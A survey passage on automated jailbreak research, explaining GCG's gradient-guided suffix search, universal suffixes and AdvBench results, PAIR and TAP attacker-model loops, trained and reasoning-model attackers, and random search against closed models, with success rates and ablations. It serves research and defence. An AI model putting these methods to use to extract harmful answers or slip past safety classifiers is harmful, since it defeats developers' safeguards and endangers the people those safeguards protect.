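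In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes within two open model families. Most of their tests used models trained for classification tasks, such as spotting spam, without any safety training. Larger models were often more robust, but not consistently. On the spam task, attacks succeeded more often against one model than against a version less than a fiftieth of its size. Among chat models with safety training, larger ones were steadily harder to attack. Larger models also needed fewer examples when trained to resist attacks, but this training used more computing power.

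*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation between size and average attack success among small models (ρ = 0.11). For two attacks that used readable text, success rose with model size (ρ = 0.44 and 0.50), perhaps because larger models understood the prompts better. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. Success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A stronger model may therefore be safer against the same attacker, but lose that advantage when the attacker also gets a better model.

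These results support only the claim that size does not reliably protect a model without suitable safety training. They do not show that larger models are generally easier to jailbreak, and size seems to help when developers also train the model to resist attacks.

Wei and colleagues suggested that fully solving the problem of competing objectives might require building human values into a model from pre-training onwards. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a modest version of this by adding documents about well-behaved AI between pre-training and later training. Behaviour improved somewhat in chat tests but matched the baseline in tests where the model acted as an agent. Documents about badly behaved AI produced a similar improvement in chat, so it is doubtful that the values in the documents were responsible.

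### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues' main recommendation for defence was "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Neither a filter nor an unaided human reviewer can recognise a harmful request written in an encoding they cannot read, so a fixed filter will miss more requests as models become able to read more encodings.

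One way to get parity is to use the model itself as the safeguard. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI taught its reasoning models the text of its safety policies and trained them to think about those policies before answering. In a published example, the o1 model receives a request in the same cipher that had confused GPT-4, decodes it, recognises the trick and refuses. This is a good counterexample to the idea that new abilities only help attackers, though it is a single example chosen by the developer.

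Reasoning may contribute less than such examples suggest. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that whether the model would refuse or comply was already strongly encoded at the start of its reasoning, and that later thinking often had little influence on the outcome. Shida and colleagues report that the model they broke with combined techniques had also received deliberative alignment.

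Companies have also strengthened the filters around their models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, trained on synthetic examples that developers can update as new attacks appear. When Zhu and colleagues tested 25 harmful biology requests against Anthropic's current classifier, most of their jailbreaks rarely got past it. Some complex ciphers got past it between 52 and 92 per cent of the time, but they reduced the model's performance by about a third.

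Safeguards as capable as the model they protect may be necessary but not sufficient. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) used Claude models as guards against encoded attacks on Claude Sonnet. The weaker guard failed, as expected, but using Sonnet as its own guard did not substantially reduce the attacks' success either. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) describes a mathematical proof that filters separate from the model have fundamental limits, and concludes that input filters cannot be the only defence.

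A guard model can miss an encoded request because it fails to decode it, or it can decode the request and still classify it as safe. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) examined the activations of two guard models to distinguish these cases. For ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 prompts in 100, and the study could not establish that either had decoded anything. With other encodings, the harmful content was sometimes recoverable from a guard's activations even though the guard classified the prompt as safe. A more capable guard would not necessarily fix those cases, because the guard already had the information it needed.

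## Gradient-guided search for adversarial suffixes

Wei and colleagues got models to begin their answers with an agreeable phrase by asking for one in plain English. In the same month, July 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a suffix that has the same effect and can be any string of tokens, readable or not. GCG mostly combined existing techniques. Programs that swapped words or letters to mislead a model had existed for years, but in June 2023 two of the best had hardly worked on a safety-trained chat model.

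### Why text was harder to attack than images

An image is a grid of numbers. To make a vision model misclassify a photograph, an attacker computes how the model's error depends on each pixel, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. The shifts can be as small as the attacker likes, and the result is always a valid image.

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts because it is made of discrete tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, far too many to try them all.

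A language model uses a lookup table to convert each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. An attacker with white-box access can adjust those numbers freely, producing a soft prompt. Zou and colleagues found it relatively easy to build attacks this way. However, the adjusted numbers usually match no entry in the table, so they can't be converted back into text, the only input a chat service accepts.

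This gap remains in newer models. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tested suffixes on the harmless task of making a model answer in German. Suffixes of 20 soft tokens worked on 97 per cent of prompts for one small model and 93 per cent for another, higher rates than a search restricted to real tokens achieved.

### Four forerunners

Some earlier methods worked with continuous numbers and converted them into tokens afterwards. GBDA, which Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, gives each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It adjusts those probabilities using gradients, then samples tokens from them. It reduced the accuracy of one news classifier from 94.2 to 2.5 per cent.

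PEZ, from *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023), keeps an adjustable list of numbers for each position. In each round it finds the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the numbers. Wen and colleagues designed it mainly to find text that would make an image generator reproduce the content or style of a given picture, not as an attack.

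Other methods used only real tokens and used the gradient to help choose which one to swap. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) did this with single letters in *HotFlip*. In one example, a classifier labelled a news story about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township, as world news with 57 per cent confidence. After they changed the last letter of "mood" in the story to a capital P, the classifier labelled it as science and technology with 95 per cent confidence.

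*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the gradient only to draw up a shortlist of swaps and then ran the model on every swap on the shortlist, whereas HotFlip relied on the gradient's estimate of which swap was best. Shin and colleagues wanted to find out what language models had learned in pre-training. When they added a few odd words to each film review, the model RoBERTa could tell positive reviews from negative ones 91 per cent of the time without further training.

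### A test with known answers

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether such methods could make chat models produce abusive language. They used GBDA and ARCA, a stronger method related to AutoPrompt, and let each choose up to 30 tokens. Against Vicuna, ARCA succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time and GBDA at most 1 per cent.

Vicuna's training may have protected it, or the attacks may have been too weak to find inputs that would have worked. To distinguish these explanations, Carlini and colleagues built test cases known to have solutions. They ran huge numbers of random token sequences through GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and recorded the rare ones that produced an unusual next word. For example, "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", but if the earlier text has opened a bracket, the model may close it instead. They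 then tested whether the attacks could find inputs that produced the same unusual words.

ARCA solved 11.1 per cent of these cases and GBDA 3.1 per cent. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6 and 9.5 per cent, so their failure against Vicuna was very weak evidence that it was safe. The researchers also attacked models that accept images, and succeeded every time by adjusting the pixels. They conjectured that a better search over text would defeat safety training too. GCG appeared a month later, with Carlini and Nasr among its authors.

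### The objective

Suppose a model refuses to reveal how a certain novel ends. The attacker picks a target opening, such as "Sure, here is how the novel ends", and calls its tokens t₁ to t_H. The search then looks for the suffix s that minimises the loss

L(s) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | request, s)

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's answer starts with exactly those tokens. That probability is a product, so the loss is a sum with one term per token:

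L(s) = −log p(t₁ | request, s) − log p(t₂ | request, s, t₁) − … − log p(t_H | request, s, t₁, …, t_H₋₁)

A loss of 5 means the opening has a probability of about 0.7 per cent, and a loss of 0 means it is certain. If the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the whole opening has a probability above one half. Each of its tokens must then have a probability above one half too, so the model always produces the opening at temperature 0.

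The attacker targets an agreeable opening rather than a complete harmful answer because there are many ways to answer a request, and the model might give any one wording a low probability even when it would answer. The same opening can also be adapted to other requests, unlike a complete answer. Targeting an opening takes less computation too, because the program can compute the loss in one pass through the model, without generating an answer and having a judge read it.

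The opening is enough because models tend to carry on as they have begun, as Carlini and colleagues had seen in their own experiments.

Zou and colleagues used a target response that repeats the request after "Sure". If the target were only "Sure", the search might find a suffix that instructs the model to ignore the request and tell a joke. The model would then say "Sure" without answering the request.

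A model can produce the full opening and still not give the attacker what they want. In one of Carlini's experiments, Vicuna produced the required insult and then explained that it was kidding and had been programmed to be polite. A low loss does not guarantee a successful jailbreak, so someone still has to judge the answer.

### Choosing the next token

Each round begins with the gradient. The program represents the token at each position as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for the token that is there and 0 for all the others. Real text never contains a half, but the model's arithmetic would accept one, so it is possible to compute how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each number. If g(a) is that rate of change for the current token a, and g(b) is the rate for a possible replacement b, then

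estimated loss after the swap = current loss + g(b) − g(a)

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible swap. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 swaps, far too many to test one by one.

The estimate is rough because it is accurate only for tiny changes, and a swap changes one number from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) calls it "by no means an accurate estimation" of the resulting loss. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position. It draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting suffix, and keeps the one with the lowest measured loss.

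A toy search with invented values shows why the testing matters. The vocabulary has four placeholder tokens, A, B, C and D. The suffix is two tokens long and starts as A A, with a loss of 5.0.

| Suffix after one swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | Loss when tested |
|---|---|---|
| B A | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| C A | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| D A | 5.4 | not tested |
| A B | 5.2 | not tested |
| A C | 3.6 | 3.9 |
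| A D | 4.3 | 4.1 |

The program shortlists the two replacements with the best estimates for each position and tests all four. B A had the best estimate, but its tested loss is higher than the starting point's. A C has the lowest tested loss, so the program keeps it, and the probability of the agreeable opening rises from 0.7 per cent to 2 per cent.

The program computes new gradients in the second round because the effect of one token depends on the others. D looked useless in the first position when the second token was A. Suppose that D makes the shortlist now that the second token is C, and that the pair D C has a tested loss of 0.6. The opening then has a probability of 55 per cent, so the model will produce it at temperature 0.

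Unlike GCG, AutoPrompt chooses one position before it tests any candidates. In the toy example, if it had chosen the first position, the best it could have found was C A, with a loss of 4.4. GCG tests the same number of candidates but spreads them over all the positions. Zou and colleagues describe this as a seemingly minor change with a surprisingly large effect.

Later work suggests that the gradient contributes less than the name GCG implies. *ADAPT* (2026) used similar searches for interpretability research and checked where the helpful swaps ranked by gradient estimate. Among the swaps that GCG tried, those with better estimates were hardly more likely to help. In a search that chose candidates without the gradient, the top-ranked tokens accounted for more than their share of improvements, but the gradient also underestimated many useful swaps. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient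 Prediction* (2026) replaces the exact gradient with a prediction that takes less compute and leaves the testing step unchanged, which is reasonable if the gradient only has to produce a decent shortlist.

### One suffix for many requests

To find a universal suffix, the program searches for one suffix that gives a low total loss across several requests, each with its own target opening. It scales each request's gradient before adding them together so that no single request dominates the shortlist.

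Zou and colleagues got better results when they introduced the requests gradually. The search starts with one of the 25 requests and adds another only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. The search can also combine the losses from several models, which is how they produced the suffixes they tried on closed models.

### Results on AdvBench

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench to test the method. It has 500 harmful strings, which the model has to reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful requests, for which an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. The researchers wrote 100 strings and 50 requests themselves and had a version of Vicuna without safety training generate more in the same style.

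"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" compared GCG with the three earlier methods on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2. Each method optimized 20 tokens for 500 rounds. The table gives success rates on 100 items per test, with Vicuna's result first and Llama 2's second.

| Method | Exact harmful string | Separate suffix for each request | One universal suffix, unseen requests |
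|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 6% / 0% |
| PEZ | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 3% / 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% / 3% | 95% / 45% | 98% / 35% |
| GCG | 88% / 57% | 99% / 56% | 98% / 84% |

The exact strings are the hardest test of the search. They average 16 tokens, and one wrong token counts as a failure. GCG made Vicuna produce 88 per cent of them, compared with 25 per cent for AutoPrompt. These successes are not quite jailbreaks in the usual sense, because the user's message consisted entirely of searched tokens and contained no request for the model to refuse.

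The two best methods, GCG and AutoPrompt, did about equally well on harmful requests against Vicuna. Llama 2 was harder to attack, and there GCG's universal suffix worked on 84 per cent of unseen requests, compared with 35 per cent for AutoPrompt's. The low rates for GBDA and PEZ serve as a rough baseline, showing that the models seldom answered these requests merely because 20 strange tokens followed them.

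Oddly, the universal suffix did better on Llama 2 than suffixes tailored to individual requests, which worked only 56 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that a search on a single request can make the opening likely through some quirk of that request, without making the model any more likely to go on to comply. A suffix that has to work on 25 requests is less likely to rely on such quirks. The universal search also used more computation, because it tested each candidate on up to 25 requests.

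The 84 per cent comes from one suffix tested on 100 requests. Sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 76 to 90 per cent, which doesn't account for the chance that another run of the search might have found a better or worse suffix. The unseen requests were also fairly similar to the 25 used in the search, because they covered the same themes and mostly came from the same generator. The result is good evidence that one suffix can work on many requests similar to those used to find it, but weaker evidence about other kinds of requests.

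GCG differs so little from AutoPrompt that Zou and colleagues wondered why nobody had found such attacks before. They suggest that earlier researchers were mostly trying to mislead text classifiers. Those attacks have to preserve the meaning of the text, because it proves nothing if a classifier misjudges a review that has turned into gibberish. An attacker targeting a chat model only needs it to answer the request, so an unreadable suffix is a weakness only if the developer filters for unreadable text.

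Some of the suffixes were partly readable. Part of one resembled a clumsy instruction to restate a sentence with the agreeable word in it, which is close to what the search was trying to achieve and to what Wei and colleagues had written by hand. The search had started from arbitrary tokens, so it reached this approach independently. Readable fragments seemed more common when the search covered several requests and models, but this is only Zou and colleagues' impression.

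### Thirty seconds of rewording

Zou and colleagues present GCG as an automatic alternative to human ingenuity, but a little manual work improved its results. One author reworded the requests that had still failed on GPT-3.5, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then succeeded. Often, asking for a different kind of document was enough. If these were the roughly 50 requests out of 388 on which every suffix had failed, the rewording took less than half an hour. For one example on Claude 2, the team also played a short word game with the model before using the suffix.

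The search for the suffix was automatic, but the strongest attack combined the suffix with hand-written text. The suffix apparently brought some requests close to the point where the model would comply, and a small change in wording was then enough to make it comply. An estimate of what a real attacker could do should include the half hour spent rewording requests by hand, since anyone able to run GCG could also rephrase a sentence.

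It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the suffix. Zou and colleagues do not report how often the reworded requests worked without it, and some might have. Testing the reworded requests without suffixes would have measured this with little extra work. Each rewording was also an extra try, which by itself can raise a success rate.

### Gradient-guided search by 2026

The original algorithm does worse on newer models, at least with modest computing power. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) re-tested it on AdvBench requests in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, with GPT-4o as the judge. The attack succeeded on 62.6 per cent of requests for a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9 per cent for one with a billion, and 4.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion.

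Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to size, but the three models came from different developers and had different safety training. The search was also less than a twelfth as large as the original, with 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds, so a larger one might have done better. The success rate also depended heavily on the judging method, rising from 62.6 to 93.3 per cent for the smallest model when every answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success.

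Developers can also make the agreeable opening less useful to an attacker. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that teaches safe behaviour in stages. It suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, and the resulting models were more robust when someone supplied the start of a harmful answer. The method should also help against GCG, because forcing a model to open with agreement achieves much less if the model can still refuse afterwards, although a suffix might affect more than the opening.

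Researchers have kept improving the search. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) describes successors that change the target opening, start from a better suffix, penalise refusals directly or put the searched tokens elsewhere in the prompt. One trains a separate model on successful suffixes to generate new ones. The paper's own method runs many short searches and continues the most promising, instead of running one long search.

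By March 2026, AI agents were designing such algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 a library of more than 30 published methods and a fixed computing budget, and had them write, test and revise new methods. One task was to make a safety classifier, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, label harmful requests as safe. The best existing method succeeded on 47.5 per cent of 40 unseen requests, and the best agent-designed method succeeded on 80 per cent.

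Most of the progress came from recombining published ideas and tuning their settings. On the separate task of forcing models to output random tokens, Claude's best algorithm built on a method that adjusts continuous numbers and later turns them into tokens. GBDA and PEZ took the same general approach in 2023 and did not produce a single exact string, but the approach itself was evidently not why they failed.

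The agents' algorithms still need the target model's gradients, as GCG did, so outsiders can run them directly only on models with public weights.

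## Language models that write jailbreak prompts

Automated prompting can attack a closed model directly, because the attacker model needs only the target's answers. The best-known method is Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao and colleagues introduced in October 2023.

### Automated red teaming before ChatGPT

The idea dates from February 2022, when Perez, Huang and colleagues used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to write questions for a chatbot built on the same model (*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, 2022). A smaller classifier flagged the chatbot's offensive replies. Gopher produced half a million questions without any training for the task, and 3.7 per cent of them drew an offensive reply.

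Reinforcement learning, which rewarded Gopher for questions that drew offensive replies, raised the rate of such replies to over 40 per cent. However, 78 per cent of the new questions contained the word "invisible", because Gopher mostly produced variations of asking what someone would do if they were invisible. Later methods also ran into this trade-off between success and variety.

Perez and colleagues used these questions to look for any failure that developers could fix before release. Most weren't jailbreaks, because they weren't written to get around a refusal. A jailbreak has to get an answer to one particular request, so the attacker model must reword the request without changing its subject.

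### How PAIR works

PAIR gives the attacker model a request and instructions that explain the task, suggest a style of persuasion and include examples. Whenever the judge rejects the target model's reply, the attacker model receives the prompt it wrote, the reply and the score. It then writes a short assessment of how to improve the prompt and tries again.

Suppose the request is for the ending of a novel. The first prompt might present the user as a teacher preparing a lesson. The target model declines but offers to discuss the book's themes, and the judge records a failure. The attacker model might then identify the pretext as too vague and write a new prompt that gives the teacher a more specific reason for needing the last chapter.

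The attacker model's conversation includes all its earlier attempts, but the target model receives each prompt without the previous ones. The target therefore cannot detect repeated attempts, and a successful prompt works on its own.

Chao and colleagues run 30 of these conversations, called streams, in parallel. Each stream has at most 3 rounds, so an attack on one request takes at most 90 queries, and each stream can use feedback only twice. The attacker model runs at temperature 1, which makes the streams differ even when they start from the same instructions. The instructions have three versions, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority.

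The search stops when the judge accepts a jailbreak as successful, so the judge's mistakes affect the results. The figures below come from the July 2024 revision of the paper, which uses Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, as the judge. Measured against the majority view of three experts on 100 examples, Llama Guard wrongly accepted 7 per cent of failed jailbreaks and missed 47 per cent of successful ones. GPT-4 agreed with the experts more often but wrongly accepted 16 per cent of failed jailbreaks.

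If the judge misses a successful jailbreak, the search may only need more queries, but if it wrongly accepts a reply, the search ends and the reply counts as a jailbreak. Because the judge checks up to 90 replies per request, even rare mistakes of this second kind could inflate the results. Llama Guard evidently handled plain refusals well, because it accepted none of the roughly 9,000 replies that Claude 2.1 would have given in a full test of 100 requests.

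PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on 88 per cent of requests, Google's Gemini Pro on 73 per cent, GPT-3.5 on 51 per cent and GPT-4 on 48 per cent, but Llama 2 on only 4 per cent.

### What the ablations show

Chao and colleagues varied the attacker model and parts of its instructions but always used Vicuna as the target. Their default attacker was Mixtral, an open model from the company Mistral.

| Version of PAIR | Success rate | Queries per success |
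|---|---|---|
| Mixtral as attacker (default) | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna as attacker | 78% | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 as attacker | 69% | 28.6 |
| Default, in the test of instructions | 93% | 13.0 |
| No example prompts | 76% | 14.0 |
| No written assessment of improvement | 87% | 14.7 |

GPT-3.5 was the worst attacker, although Chao and colleagues list it as about three times the size of Mixtral. They suggest that its safety training hindered it and that open models were easier to keep to the required output format.

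Later work supports the first explanation. Panfilov and colleagues trained 22 open models to stop refusing, then used them as attackers. Their average attack success rose almost in a straight line with general ability (ρ above 0.84). GPT-3.5 may have been able to write good attacks but more likely to refuse. Scores in subjects such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and mathematics, which fits the idea that these attacks depend on persuasion. This difference is only suggestive, because more capable models score higher on nearly every test.

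PAIR's default version scored 88 per cent in one test and 93 per cent in another, apparently with the same settings, so results seem to vary by several points between runs. Removing the written assessment lowered the score by 6 points, which is hardly more than that variation. Removing the examples lowered it by 17 points and made the prompts more direct and less inventive. Some of PAIR's success therefore came from the people who had put examples of good attacks into its instructions.

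Role-play produced 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks on Vicuna, and appeals to authority were usually the least effective. The attacker model's instructions suggested role-play, but unlike users who pasted in shared prompts, the model could fit a new character and story to each request in seconds.

### Refinement or repeated sampling

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) had most of its successes in the first or second round, and first-round prompts use no feedback. Longer conversations brought diminishing returns, and performance fell beyond 50 rounds because the attacker model kept repeating itself.

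The search stops as soon as one prompt works, so most successes can come early even if later prompts are just as good. The early successes therefore don't prove that feedback is useless. Suppose every prompt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, with or without feedback. The 30 prompts in the first round then succeed on 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent, of requests. The second round adds 25 per cent and the third 14 per cent, for a total of 84 per cent.

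If feedback doubled the chance of success to 4 per cent in the second and third rounds, the total would be

1 − (0.98 × 0.96 × 0.96)³⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

So refinement could improve the prompts considerably and still add only 11 points, because 90 independent tries already do so well. In practice the tries are not independent, and some requests are much harder than others, so repeated sampling would do worse than this.

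The judge's score seems to do little to help the attacker model refine its prompts. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attacker models and a range of judges. Better judges more reliably picked out the most promising prompt, but the chance that at least one of 25 prompts worked stayed nearly constant across judges. The attacker model also reads the target model's reply and might learn more from that.

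In its comparison of attacks, *SoK* (2026) found that PAIR's prompts worked better on average on other models than on the one used to develop them. If refinement had fitted the prompts closely to that model's weaknesses, they should have worked best there. The result suggests that the prompts are generally persuasive rather than closely tailored, although the other models may simply have been easier to jailbreak.

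An attack with no feedback loop can also work well. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (November 2023), Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues had GPT-4 invent characters who would go along with a request, then write prompts telling the target model to become them. They used five characters for each of 43 harmful topics and three prompts for each character, and kept all the prompts. The share of harmful replies rose from 0.23 to 42.5 per cent on GPT-4, from 1.4 to 61.0 per cent on Claude 2 and from 0.23 to 35.9 per cent on Vicuna.

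Those rates are calculated per reply rather than from the best of many tries. They are not quite comparable with PAIR's because some of the questions were innocuous when asked plainly, such as one about the roles of men and women in society. A model could give a harmless answer to that question without refusing, so the baseline does not measure refusals alone.

Human help made the method stronger. Shah and colleagues estimate that writing a successful attack of this kind by hand took one to four hours. When a person corrected GPT-4's drafts and continued the conversation, an attack took 10 to 30 minutes, and the method worked for almost every topic.

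### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

In December 2023 *Tree of Attacks* (2023) introduced a method that chooses which attempts to refine. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) starts from PAIR's attacker model and judge, and repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model writes four new versions of each prompt it is working on.
2. A second model, the evaluator, discards any version that no longer asks for the same thing.
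3. The target model answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10.
4. If no answer scores 10, the program keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores and begins another round.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on TAP, describes TAP's method as a beam search, a standard technique that explores many options but keeps only the best few at each step. Ten rounds can take up to 400 queries, but the search usually stops much sooner.

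*Tree of Attacks* compared the methods on 50 requests, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. The table includes only some of the targets.

| Target model | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean queries | TAP: success | TAP: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
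| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

These counts include requests on which the attack failed, unlike those in the original tests of PAIR, so they give a better idea of how many queries an attacker should expect to need for a new request. But they cover only queries to the target model, and TAP also uses the evaluator to screen every prompt. The researchers put the total cost at under $3 per request for the closed models they tested with GPT-4 as evaluator.

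The size of TAP's advantage also depends on who judges the answers. In a check against human labels, GPT-4 as judge counted 13 per cent of failed jailbreaks as successes. When people judged GPT-4 Turbo's answers instead, TAP's lead over PAIR fell from the 40 percentage points in the table to 18, which is still a clear improvement.

To find out what each part contributed, the researchers removed branching and pruning in turn, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target.

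| Version | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without discarding off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching, repeated 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |

Discarding off-topic prompts saved more than half of the queries. In PAIR, most of the attacker model's prompts drifted away from the request, and one off-topic prompt made the next more likely to be off-topic too. Discarding them also raised the success rate, probably because they could otherwise push better prompts out of the ten places.

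Branching made the larger difference to success. Without it, the method follows one line of prompts at a time. Failed requests averaged at most about 63 queries over 40 repetitions, or fewer than two per line, even assuming that every successful request needed only one query. Most lines must have ended almost at once, presumably because the evaluator had discarded their only prompt.

That version was therefore close to repeated sampling, and it did much worse than the full method. This is better evidence that refinement helps than anything in the original tests of PAIR, at least when the program can choose which attempts to refine.

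But variety may explain part of the gain. The researchers noticed that many of PAIR's first-round prompts used nearly identical strategies, because every stream began with the same conversation history. In TAP, the histories soon diverge, so the later prompts have different starting points. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this variety from the effect of building on better prompts, and it covers only 50 requests and one target.

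### Training an attacker model

Developers can also train a model in advance to write attacks, which reduces the need for feedback during the attack. In 2024 Zeng and colleagues rephrased harmful requests using persuasion techniques from human communication, then trained an attacker model on the results. The revised version of PAIR bases its choice of persuasion styles on their work.

Panfilov and colleagues compared an adapted version of these persuasion prompts with PAIR and TAP. With the same number of queries, the persuasion prompts did worse overall but better on the more resistant targets. TAP had the highest success rate overall when the target was much more capable than the attacker.

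A trained attacker model can succeed on its first try. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) trained a model to place requests inside stories and gave it one attempt at each of 200 unseen requests. It succeeded on 81.0 per cent, compared with 12.0 per cent for an untrained attacker and 1.5 per cent for the plain requests. PAIR may therefore have needed many attempts partly because its attacker model had little training in the task.

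Panfilov and colleagues note that attacker models trained against a particular target often do poorly against newer targets.

### Reasoning models as attackers

The attacker models in PAIR and TAP were weak by later standards. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested four reasoning models as attackers. Such models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each attacker held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, covering 70 harmful requests. Unlike in PAIR, the target model saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could build up to a request gradually.

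The study's headline success rate is 97.14 per cent, or 68 of 70 requests. It counts a request as a success if any of the 36 attacker-target pairs produced an answer with the highest harm score. This pools up to 360 replies per request, so the rate is a poor measure of how a given attacker would do against a given target.

With results pooled over the nine targets, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded as an attacker on 90 per cent of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71 per cent and Qwen3 235B on only 13 per cent. Reasoning ability alone was evidently not enough to make a model an effective attacker. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target model, or misread its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

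Hagendorff and colleagues argue that this kind of reasoning was necessary, because DeepSeek-V3, which lacks it, almost always failed as an attacker. Only 4 of the 900 replies it obtained (0.4 per cent) received the highest harm score, compared with 2.3 to 7.9 per cent for the reasoning models, depending on the type of request. The difference is large, but a test of one non-reasoning model on a small set of requests is weak evidence for a general rule. PAIR and TAP had succeeded with non-reasoning attackers, though against older targets.

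The reasoning models were persistent, but most of their strategies were already in the researchers' instructions. They used flattery or tried to build rapport in about 85 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew from the conversation on ethical grounds after obtaining harmful material.

The choice of target mattered at least as much as the choice of attacker. The pooled success rate of all four attackers was 90 per cent against DeepSeek-V3, 61 per cent against GPT-4o, 34 per cent against OpenAI's o4-mini and 3 per cent against Claude 4 Sonnet. Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which more capable models undermine the safety of earlier ones. But Claude 4 Sonnet, a target from the same period as the attackers, mostly resisted them, at least for ten turns.

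Adding a fixed reminder to every message, telling the target model to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful, also reduced jailbreaks. With the reminder, only 5 of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 led to a jailbreak. The researchers tested this on ten requests with DeepSeek-R1 as the only attacker, and did not establish how much the reminder would reduce the target model's usefulness in ordinary conversations.

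## Random search and repeated sampling

Brute-force search, like automated prompting, can work without gradients. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) replaced GCG's gradient-guided choice of tokens with random changes. They published the first version in April 2024 and later added newer models.

### Keeping the changes that help

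The program adds a suffix to the request, changes a few adjacent tokens at a random position, and checks how likely the model is to begin its answer with an agreeable word. It keeps the change if that probability rises and undoes it otherwise. Suppose a model asked for the ending of a novel has a 0.1 per cent chance of opening with "Sure". The program keeps a change that raises this to 0.3 per cent, then undoes the next one if it lowers the chance to 0.2 per cent. After enough rounds, "Sure" may become the most likely first word. The method's success is consistent with the later finding that GCG's gradient estimates poorly predict which swaps will help.

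The search needs only grey-box access, meaning that the attacker must be able to see token probabilities but doesn't need the model's weights. OpenAI's service had returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens since December 2023, and hand-written instructions were often enough to get "Sure" into the top 20. The researchers could therefore run the search directly on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which was impossible with GCG.

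Random search was harder on GPT-4 Turbo because the model returned different probabilities for the same prompt, even at temperature 0, so it was sometimes unclear whether a change had helped. OpenAI had also stopped two earlier search attacks by changing how one of its settings affected the reported probabilities.

The attack combined random search with a hand-written prompt template. The template's rules, similar to those Wei and colleagues had tested, told the model how to begin its response and which refusal phrases to avoid. For harder requests, the search could start from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one, a technique Andriushchenko and colleagues call self-transfer. The table shows the share of 50 AdvBench requests that succeeded as the researchers added each part.

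| Target model | Template only | Template and random search | With self-transfer as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed | not needed |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
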